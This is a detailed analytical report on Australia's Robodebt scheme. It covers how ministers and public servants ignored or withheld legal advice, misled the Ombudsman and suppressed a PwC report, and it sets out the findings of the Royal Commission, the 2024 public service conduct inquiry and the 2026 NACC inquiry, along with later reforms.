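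Robert was also the minister who ended averaging. In late October 2019 he learned that the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, considered it unlawful. On 8 November he told Renée Leon, who had succeeded Kathryn Campbell as secretary of DHS, to stop using the tax data to raise debts. Leon recalled that she advised him to apologise and he replied, "We absolutely will not be doing that, we will double down". Holmes found that he probably used the expression, but took him to mean that the government would find other ways to recover debts and would not admit error, rather than that he rejected the legal opinion.

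### Why warnings did not travel

All four ministers could say, with some truth, that officials had not told them enough. Holmes attributed much of this to pressure from ministers themselves. Governments saw social security as a reliable source of savings. Finn Pratt, the secretary of DSS, testified that choosing between savings proposals meant weighing the money against the "political pain". DHS staff felt they had to "just get it done", and doubts about a half-developed idea were either not raised or not heard.

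Once the savings were in the budget, officials treated them as a promise. The online system went live in July 2016 with multiple faults, but the focus on savings meant it was "never an option to stop". In December 2016, as complaints mounted, the government approved further compliance measures that it had promised at the election. The expected savings contributed significantly to its plan for a balanced budget.

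In May and June 2015, DHS piloted the manual process on 1,000 recipients and then on another 1,600. About 60 per cent did not respond, far more than the budget estimates had assumed. DHS would average the income of the people who did not respond.

Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for Campbell, but an email of 25 November 2015 recorded that Mark Withnell, the general manager, had said it was "not progressing to the Secretary". Holmes thought either that Campbell had heard the results orally because she preferred not to have them in writing, or that staff had been afraid to give her bad news, a fear that Scott Britton described in his evidence. Holmes thought neither explanation reflected well on Campbell's management. By November the manual version had been running for almost five months, but the online launch was still more than seven months away, so there was time to use the pilot's findings.

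Rivalry between the departments made things worse. DSS was responsible for policy, but DHS developed Robodebt and gave DSS only a minor role. Some DHS staff were reluctant to share the proposal, and DSS commonly shared its legal advice only when asked. Holmes described a "chasm" between the two departments and counted it among the causes of the Scheme. Ray Griggs, who was running DSS by the time of the Royal Commission, thought ministers would have been more likely to get the right advice if DSS had led the proposal. That is plausible for 2015, when DSS had the right advice on file, but less convincing for 2017, when DSS officials helped to keep that advice from the Ombudsman.

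DHS also had accurate warnings from its own staff. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw in 2015 that the new process could not collect the information needed to investigate a discrepancy or calculate a debt properly. In early 2016, months before the online launch, she raised her concerns with her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then took them to her assistant director and director.

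On 25 January 2017, Taylor emailed Campbell. The same day, Campbell wrote to staff, blaming misrepresentations in the media and assuring them that DHS had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Holmes found that this assurance was false and irrelevant to people's complaints. She also found that Campbell failed to engage with the concerns of Taylor and another whistleblower.

The public service union wrote to ministers and executives from early 2017 and received little meaningful response. Holmes did not treat the staff who gave evidence as typical of everyone in DHS. But Taylor was right about the process, and the department could have checked what she told it without a representative sample.

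### The report that DHS paid for and never received

Campbell sought outside help with the Scheme's operating problems. On 31 January 2017 she called Terry Weber, a partner at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), and DHS engaged the firm for $853,859 before tax. PwC was not going to examine the main question, whether averaging produced accurate debts, but its contract required a final report.

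Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary, supervised the work closely and repeatedly asked for changes to PwC's slides. In one late-night email she suggested that, if PwC agreed, the slides should clearly state that dealing with most people online was the right approach. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, another partner, Shane West, asked Weber in April how far they were "selling the message of Malisa in particular" instead of presenting their own views.

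PwC presented its slides to Tudge on 22 May. Eight days later it had a 106-page draft report, which found that DHS needed to redesign how it was carrying out the measures and revise the savings it expected. PwC never delivered the final version, and neither organisation has a written record of why. In June DHS asked for the last invoice and paid it, bringing the total it paid PwC to $939,244.90 including tax.

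Holmes concluded that Campbell had made the decision. Campbell had started the engagement and attended the presentations, and Weber accepted that he might have had the conversation with her. Holmes thought the report was far more critical than the slides, and inferred that Campbell wanted to protect the department's reputation and her own.

Kylie Kilgour, who led the NACC's investigation, found in 2026 that Golightly had more likely than not made the decision without Campbell. Golightly administered the contract, dealt with PwC from day to day and had already tried to skew its results. Kilgour also thought Golightly was obsessively worried about criticism, whereas Campbell seemed more interested in fixing the problems. Campbell denied on oath taking any part in the decision.

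Kilgour's finding is better supported, because the emails show Golightly trying to influence PwC's work, while they show Campbell requesting only some minor changes to the slides. But no witness remembered either woman giving the instruction, and Kilgour's comparison of their characters is a matter of judgement.

The two inquiries agree that the motive was to protect the department's reputation. Jason McNamara, the DHS official who managed the work, told the NACC that the report was no more critical than the slides. But the slides were attached to a Cabinet submission and so were likely to stay secret, whereas a separate report might leak or be released under freedom of information law. Holmes wanted to reduce this kind of Cabinet secrecy.

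### The conduct findings of 2024

The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards in the federal public service, examined 16 current and former officials under the service's Code of Conduct. Its head, Gordon de Brouwer, announced on 13 September 2024 that 12 of them had breached the code a total of 97 times. He named only Campbell and Leon, because they had run the department responsible for the Scheme. He withheld the other ten names partly because publicity could cause people to lose their current jobs over breaches that would not have led to dismissal.

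The reviewers upheld six allegations against Campbell. Four concerned things she failed to do in 2017:

- ensure that DHS sought legal advice on the Scheme
- respond sufficiently to public criticism and some whistleblower complaints
- investigate legal problems that a speaker raised at an administrative law conference
- make sure her minister knew about those criticisms.

They also found that she had created and allowed a culture, including aggressive and abusive behaviour by a deputy secretary, that kept DHS from properly considering problems with the Scheme. They found that she had caused averaging to resume in August 2017, after a partial suspension, when she knew or ought to have known that the debts might be inaccurate.

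These were breaches of the duty of care and diligence and of public service values, and none involved a finding of dishonesty. The reviewers did not uphold allegations that Campbell had misled Cabinet, stopped the preparation of legal advice or failed in her legal obligations over the PwC contract. Kilgour later cleared her on the same three subjects. Later inquiries have therefore supported Holmes's criticism of Campbell's leadership but cast doubt on her findings about Campbell's intentions.

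The reviewers upheld four allegations against Leon, two about what she told the Ombudsman and two about delays in seeking and acting on the Solicitor-General's opinion. They found 13 breaches by Leon and 12 by Campbell, but a single act can breach several parts of the code, so the higher total does not mean that Leon behaved worse. Some of her breaches involved the duty to act honestly and with integrity, including her delay in passing on the opinion, in which Holmes had seen no suggestion of bad faith.

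The other ten officials accounted for 72 breaches, such as misleading ministers and telling staff not to consult people with a direct interest in the accuracy of advice. The inquiry recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for the four who were still public servants, one of whom retired before the penalty took effect. Former officials, including Campbell and Leon, must disclose the findings if asked when they seek government work in the next five years. ACOSS pointed out that de Brouwer could not impose any sanction on the two former secretaries. Two people later complained about how he ran the inquiry, and two independent investigations upheld his conduct, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Two independent investigations affirm the conduct of the APS Commissioner*.

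Some of those affected argued that de Brouwer had no express power to investigate former heads of departments. Holmes had recommended removing this uncertainty, and Parliament did so in August 2024, less than a month before de Brouwer announced the results of his inquiry. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes* explains that the amendment also validated reviews begun after 7 July 2023. Holmes had wanted Parliament to go further and allow a formal declaration against former officials. Under the Queensland law she cited, such a declaration states the penalty the person would have received if they had stayed in the job.

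Her other recommendations on the public service aim to bring senior officials closer to recipients and junior staff. Executives at Services Australia would spend time in front-line jobs, and the agency would consult front-line staff when it designed new programs. The government would review the structure of the whole social services portfolio. New public servants would learn their legal duties at induction, and the service would set standards for recording important decisions. Better records would have helped in both cases above, since Holmes had to guess why the pilot brief stopped and two inquiries had to infer who stopped the PwC report. But she doubted that rules would be enough. She wrote that lasting change would depend on the government of the day, because culture is "set from the top down".

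### Penalties for officials, elections for ministers

It looks unfair for only officials to face consequences if ministers set the culture. The World Socialist Web Site made this objection the day after the report came out, arguing that Holmes had singled out officials and lawyers for referral even though her report described intense pressure on them from ministers. It was wrong about the referrals, because the sealed chapter turned out to include Morrison, but its complaint about the outcome has proved more accurate. The NACC found only officials corrupt, and the Code of Conduct applies to public servants, not to ministers or their political advisers. Holmes did support a separate code for the advisers.

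Holmes left it to Parliament and voters to judge Marise Payne's political responsibility for her department. This restraint makes sense because an unelected commissioner should not decide which politicians deserve to hold office.

But the argument fits Payne's case better than Tudge's or Robert's. Payne's case was about responsibility for what other people had done, whereas Holmes criticised Tudge and Robert for what they did and said themselves. An official who knowingly gave out false figures could face a conduct inquiry and lose their job. For a minister, the equivalent penalty is political, and it depends on voters knowing the facts in time. Voters had removed the government in May 2022, before the Royal Commission began. Robert had since resigned from parliament. The by-election for his seat was still to come when the report appeared, according to InQueensland (2023), but his constituents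 could no longer vote on him.

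## Why legal advice, the tribunal and the Ombudsman did not stop the Scheme

Government lawyers, a tribunal and the Commonwealth Ombudsman all looked at income averaging while the Scheme was running, and from early 2017 some of them concluded or suspected that it was unlawful. DHS kept raising debts based on averaging until November 2019.

Neither the lawyers, the tribunal nor the Ombudsman could order the Scheme to end. Lawyers could only advise, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) could overturn only one person's debt at a time, and the Ombudsman could investigate and publish a report but could not reverse a decision. All three relied on the departments to tell them the truth or to act on their conclusions.

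### Advice that officials did not want in writing

In early January 2017, when the media were reporting many complaints about the online system, Malisa Golightly and other officials repeatedly assured the acting secretary of DHS that averaging was a longstanding practice. He wanted to know whether it was legal, and on 6 January he asked for advice, which DHS still did not have 18 months into the Scheme.

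Holmes found that Kathryn Campbell learned of the request and told staff to stop working on it. According to the Attorney-General's Department, Holmes thought Campbell worried that the answer might reveal the Scheme's unlawfulness to the Ombudsman, who was beginning an investigation. Later inquiries did not uphold this allegation. Nobody had recorded the decision to drop the request, so each inquiry had to reconstruct it from memories and surrounding emails.

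Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer at DHS, could still have raised the alarm. On 21 January Golightly emailed her about the media coverage, using the phrase "not scare the horses". Holmes took this to mean that Golightly wanted DHS's own lawyers, rather than outside ones, to confirm that averaging was lawful. Musolino's staff had found only "weak" and "unconvincing" arguments for it. Musolino said she had not read one of their advices because she relied on a colleague to collate the responses, but Holmes rejected this.

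Musolino never told the executives in writing that their position was weak or that they needed independent advice. Holmes inferred that Musolino knew they did not want to be told this. A written warning would have made it hard for Campbell and Golightly to explain why they had not sought an outside opinion.

DSS did get written advice supporting the Scheme. On 18 January Emma Kate McGuirk, a DSS official, put the question to Anne Pulford, a lawyer who had worked on the 2014 advice. Pulford now wrote that DHS could act on averaged income "as a last resort" if a recipient had passed up the chance to provide better information. She cited no legislation or case to support this, according to Holmes's overview in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

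Holmes found that the 2017 advice was wrong, and that this was most likely obvious to Pulford. She also found that pressure from McGuirk influenced the advice, but did not find that McGuirk had dictated its contents. McGuirk said she had been genuinely unsure what the 2014 advice meant. Holmes didn't accept that, and thought the request probably came from a perceived need to justify the Scheme while the Ombudsman was looking at it.

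More broadly, Holmes criticised the lawyers in both departments as "remarkably passive". Despite the number of lawyers involved, she wrote, "so little attention was paid" to the legislation on entitlements and debts, as quoted in Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*.

### A conversation nobody wrote down

The Office of Legal Services Coordination, which oversees how federal departments use lawyers, had a chance to intervene the same month. Departments must report significant legal issues to it or to the Attorney-General. In the first week of January, it asked DHS whether the Scheme raised such an issue. The Office's preliminary view was that it did.

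Sara Samios, who worked in the office, recalled that she then spoke to Musolino, who told her there was no significant legal issue. The office let the matter drop. Neither woman made a note of the conversation, and Samios agreed that an email confirming it would have taken two minutes. Nobody from the office asked DSS, which had the 2014 advice on file.

Holmes called this a major missed opportunity and thought a report in early 2017 might have ended the Scheme sooner. But she acknowledged that the office had no power to force DHS to report, and that further questions might have produced the same answer. The Commonwealth conceded that the two departments should have reported the issue together.

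In July the barrister Peter Hanks criticised the Scheme's legal basis at an administrative law conference. While he was still speaking, a DHS lawyer emailed summaries to Musolino, who forwarded one to Campbell that evening. Musolino did not recommend outside advice and Campbell did not ask for any. Campbell's solicitors argued that her lawyers had never proposed further action. Holmes was more concerned that a departmental secretary could read Hanks's arguments and show so little interest in them.

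### How drafts disappeared

Renée Leon replaced Campbell at DHS in September 2017. In February 2018, Musolino told her about a tribunal decision that criticised the online system. Leon asked, "Did we make an error?" and Musolino said no. Around the time of their April meeting, Leon asked more than once whether the program was lawful. By her account, Musolino assured her that it was, citing a long-standing principle that officials may rely on the best evidence available.

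Holmes said the expression "best available evidence" had no particular legal status. The evidence still has to be capable of proving the debt. She considered it reasonable for a new secretary to trust her chief lawyer on this. In Holmes's view, Musolino's silence in 2017 had trapped her, because candid advice in 2018 would have raised the question of why she had not given it earlier.

Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at DSS, had been worried about averaging since early 2017, but her managers had refused her request for external advice. In mid-2018 DHS sent DSS a tribunal decision that averaging was unlawful. Allyson Essex, a branch manager who had come to share Lumley's concern, had DSS's lawyers instruct the law firm Clayton Utz. On 14 August the firm sent a draft advising that DSS could not determine a person's entitlement by averaging their employer's figures.

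Essex agreed in September that staff should prepare a brief for the minister, but nothing came of it. In late November she sent another manager an email headed "robo debt – context" that did not mention the advice. Lumley gave her a folder containing all the legal advice and a chronology, and in December asked again what was happening. Essex said she had told two senior colleagues about the draft. Both denied it. Holmes believed them and suggested that Essex may have "dithered" because the advice would be so awkward for Campbell, by then secretary of DSS. Lawyers Weekly reported that Campbell said she did not learn of the advice until November 2019.

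DSS paid Clayton Utz's invoice without asking for a final version, which was apparently normal practice. The department's lawyers left it to the officials who had requested an advice to decide what to do with it, so a draft could stay with a branch manager indefinitely. Drafts did not automatically go to the secretary or the minister, and DSS did not share this one with DHS, which was still raising the debts. Holmes thought the advice should at the very least have led to an immediate request for the Solicitor-General's opinion, but that request was not made for another year.

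### Keeping the question from a judge

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. On 27 March the Australian Government Solicitor gave DHS draft advice that she had good prospects of success. No legislation allowed DHS to treat her irregular pay as regular. The draft recommended getting the view of senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, before deciding what to do about the whole Scheme.

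DHS recalculated Masterton's debt from other evidence to bring it to nil, hoping this would end the case, when it could have conceded or let the court decide. Holmes called the Commonwealth's conduct disingenuous but did not attribute bad faith to Leon, who was following her officials' advice. The Commonwealth also tried to avoid a ruling in Deanna Amato's case, which began in June.

DHS took five months to prepare and deliver the brief to the Solicitor-General. In his opinion, which arrived on 24 September, he said that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer reported. Musolino gave the opinion to Leon that day. On 11 October another barrister advised that the Commonwealth had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. Stuart Robert, the minister, did not hear about the Solicitor-General's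 opinion until 29 October. Government rules required the agency to share the opinion, but DSS did not receive it until 7 November.

Holmes thought the delay might partly reflect a culture that discouraged bad news. The opinion eventually had an effect because it reached a minister in final form while the government faced a court case it expected to lose. Clayton Utz had reached much the same conclusion in its advice 13 months earlier.

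### A ruling that applied to one person

People with a Robodebt could ask the AAT to review it. They first had to understand how DHS had calculated the debt, but its documents made that almost impossible. Those who did seek a review sometimes won. Terry Carney, a law professor who was then a tribunal member, made the best-known of these decisions on 8 March 2017.

Carney held that averaged tax data was not enough to prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. He set the debt aside and sent the case back to DHS with a direction not to use averaging again. DHS was to work from fortnightly pay records, which it had statutory powers to obtain. The Solicitor-General gave essentially the same answer two and a half years later.

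A DHS lawyer reviewed Carney's decision and found no legal error or grounds for appeal, and a second lawyer agreed. Elizabeth Bundy, who managed DHS's appeals branch, accepted at the Royal Commission that not appealing amounted to admitting the decision was correct. She had sent Musolino summaries of the tribunal cases in April and May 2017. DHS followed Carney's direction in that case but kept averaging other people's income.

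A first-tier tribunal decision did not bind DHS in other cases, but the law required the secretary of DSS to apply policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. If DHS thought Carney was wrong, its agreement with DSS required it to refer the case for a possible appeal to the tribunal's second tier. DHS said it had been reluctant to put recipients through appeals. Holmes wrote that "one is entitled to be cynical" about that, and that even a genuine concern for applicants would not have outweighed the legality of a government program.

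DHS also argued that it could continue because not all tribunal members agreed with Carney. But the AAT did not publish first-tier decisions, and DHS did not tell other members about the cases it had lost or its choice not to appeal them, which helped preserve the disagreement it relied on. Holmes found that this silence breached DHS's duty as a model litigant, which requires the Commonwealth to deal fairly in legal proceedings. The Commonwealth disputed the breach.

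DSS began an appeal against a decision of 4 May 2018, then discontinued it. A DHS lawyer had warned that an appeal would make the question of illegality public and undermine the "whole approach" of the online system.

Holmes listed the AAT among the checks that had failed to hinder the Scheme, but her own account puts most of the blame on the departments. Tribunal members who ruled against averaging did their job, and the departments then applied each ruling only to the case it decided. Publishing the rulings would have made that much harder, because a welfare lawyer could have used Carney's reasons to argue the next client's case.

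### What DSS told the Ombudsman

In January 2017 the Ombudsman began an "own motion" investigation, meaning that the office had chosen to look at the Scheme as a whole. The investigation's scope included whether the Scheme complied with the law. On 16 January the Ombudsman's staff met officials including Serena Wilson, Catherine Halbert and McGuirk of DSS. All three knew that DSS had legal advice against averaging, but none of them mentioned it.

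On 19 February Louise MacLeod, a senior official in the Ombudsman's office, asked DSS for the legal basis of averaging. Pulford told her colleagues that the request covered the 2014 advice, and on 23 February they drafted a reply with both advices attached. The version that went to the Ombudsman included only the favourable advice. Holmes found that Wilson had decided to withhold the other.

The omission soon came to light because DHS had separately given the Ombudsman the Executive Minute that Scott Morrison signed in 2015, which referred to a need for legislation. MacLeod wrote again on 24 February to ask about it. On 1 March DSS sent both advices and explained why they differed. It said legislation was no longer necessary because, after DSS raised concerns in 2015, DHS had changed the process to let recipients correct the tax office's figures.

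The explanation was false, because the chance to correct the figures had always been part of the plan. Holmes also objected that it made no sense, according to barnoldlaw's copy of the overview. A chance to reply did not make averaging lawful. DSS also withheld the instructions behind the 2014 advice, which would have shown that the lawyers were considering the same proposal.

DHS was little more forthcoming. Musolino knew that two pieces of advice from her own lawyers fell within the Ombudsman's request and did not make sure he received them. Finn Pratt, the secretary of DSS, then signed a letter stating that the Scheme operated in line with legislative requirements. He had not seen the 2014 advice and did not ask whether his department had any. The Ombudsman gave the letter considerable weight and printed it as an appendix.

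### What the Ombudsman could still have done

In April 2017 the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, published a report that criticised the planning of the online system and its communication with recipients, but concluded that the system's rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". For years, ministers and officials cited this conclusion as proof that the Scheme was legal. Alan Tudge did so knowing that the report did not answer the main objections. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission also summarised the report as finding that the system complied with the law.

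Glenn said he had made no such finding. He told the Royal Commission that he could not reach a clear view and "chose not to comment on legality", according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). His staff were concerned but "couldn't land a crisp, contrary view". He accepted that he should have said plainly that the report did not address legality.

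In a passage quoted in the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues*, Holmes wrote that officials had set out to mislead the Ombudsman, and that this was "coupled with deficiencies in the Ombudsman's own processes". The office did not have the 2014 advice until 1 March, so it could not be expected to act on it before then. After that it had both advices and the Executive Minute, and more than a month before publication to consider why they conflicted.

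The Ombudsman's office had the power to compel documents and answers, with penalties for refusal, but it only made requests. It did not get its own legal advice or refer the question of legality to the AAT. Glenn later said that, knowing what he now knew, he would have handled the question of a referral differently. He also left out a passage about legality that his staff had drafted. Holmes thought he should have included it even though the question was unresolved. That seems right, since an Ombudsman can report a serious doubt without ruling on it.

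DHS officials treated the wording of the Ombudsman's report as negotiable, and nobody in the Ombudsman's office seems to have corrected them. Holmes concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good" because it gave the Scheme a "veneer of legitimacy" (quoted in The Canberra Times, *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*). The office did not correct the public record when others overstated its findings.

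The Ombudsman's office had a second chance in 2019. Michael Manthorpe, by then the Ombudsman, was checking whether DHS had carried out the 2017 recommendations, and in February he sent Leon a draft with a section on the Scheme's legality. She met him on 1 March and argued for removing the section. There is evidence that on 7 March she agreed DHS should ask the Australian Government Solicitor about its chances in Masterton's case. The next day she wrote to Manthorpe that the legal position was "not uncertain", and that commenting on it might influence the court. On 13 March he told her he would take the section out.

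Holmes found that Leon's assurance was misleading and had no proper basis, and that her concern for the court was not genuine. The Government Solicitor's draft advice reached Leon on 27 March. Two days later Manthorpe sent her the final report under embargo, but she did not tell him that the advice contradicted her letter. Leon's trust in Musolino is a fair defence of what she believed in early 2018, but a weaker one a year later, when she had seen enough to raise doubts and was seeking new advice herself. Manthorpe could have kept the section, because Leon had no power to remove it.

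### The privacy regulator's narrow reviews

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which enforces privacy law, had $4.7 million over four years to oversee the privacy risks of a related data-matching measure. It carried out three reviews relevant to Robodebt. All three were assessments with a limited scope, in which the office had no power to demand records. It could have opened a full investigation but preferred to encourage voluntary compliance.

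There were problems for the regulator to find. DHS kept old tax data and used it for the Scheme, although its own protocol required it to destroy that data, and Holmes saw a serious question about whether the tax office had lawfully disclosed the data at all. She called the regulator's approach "too muted" and its assessments "of little real consequence". The current and former commissioners declined to give evidence, and she made no findings about either of them personally.

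### What the NACC decided in 2026

Holmes referred Wilson and Halbert to the NACC for misleading the Ombudsman. She referred Musolino for dishonestly failing to advise DHS executives in 2017 and for dishonestly overstating the legal position to Leon in 2018, partly by citing a principle that Musolino knew did not exist.

Kylie Kilgour agreed with Holmes about Wilson, concluding that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, by leaving the 2014 advice out of the first reply and by making three claims in the second that she knew were misleading. The claims were that DHS had adjusted its use of averaging, that DSS had therefore dropped its demand for legislation, and that the 2014 advice had concerned a different proposal. Kilgour classed this dishonest performance of Wilson's duties as serious corrupt conduct.

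Wilson's evidence made the case against her stronger than it had been in 2023. At the Royal Commission she could not remember who had withheld the advice, but she told the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) that it was probably her. She also said she had believed that the online system did not use averaging, which is hard to reconcile with her telling the Ombudsman that the Department of Human Services had changed how it used averaging. A criminal court could not hear this evidence. The NACC concluded that, without it, a jury could not rule out that someone else had removed the advice or that Wilson had believed the explanation.

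Kilgour found no corrupt conduct by Halbert or Musolino. The finding on Halbert differs sharply from that of Holmes, who found that Halbert had settled the reply of 1 March knowing it was false. The finding on Musolino conflicts less with the Royal Commission's account, because her assurances to Leon were legally unsound whether or not she gave them honestly, and she had accepted at the Royal Commission that she failed to set up a system for monitoring legal issues in tribunal decisions.

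### Repairing the checks

The government has replaced the AAT with the Administrative Review Tribunal and revived the Administrative Review Council. Holmes wanted the council, or a similar body, to review how the Commonwealth makes decisions and to train public servants in administrative law.

Replacing the AAT would not by itself have made Carney's ruling more visible, so Holmes recommended that the new tribunal publish first-tier social security decisions that involve significant points of law or affect policy. She also asked both departments to set up systems for bringing such decisions to senior officials' attention. The government accepted these proposals, at least in principle.

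The Commissioner proposed that departments have three months from receiving draft legal advice to get a final version or record why they did not need one. Under that rule, DSS would have had to do one or the other with the Clayton Utz draft by mid-November 2018. She also proposed that the Government Solicitor sit on the panels that choose departments' chief lawyers, to make it harder for a secretary to appoint someone compliant.

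A bill introduced in 2024 required agency heads and their staff to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee explained that the bill would also let investigators search an agency's computer systems remotely, so that they would not depend on officials to decide which documents were relevant. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that the government had implemented the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

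Civil Liberties Australia, an advocacy group, told the Senate committee that the bill was piecemeal and could not guarantee a tough Ombudsman. Matthew Groves, a law professor, called it a small and sensible part of a wider set of reforms. Both were right. With direct access to DSS's files, MacLeod's team could have found the 2014 advice and the instructions behind it without asking Wilson. But Glenn had the advice before he published, and no new search power would have made him include the passage on legality.
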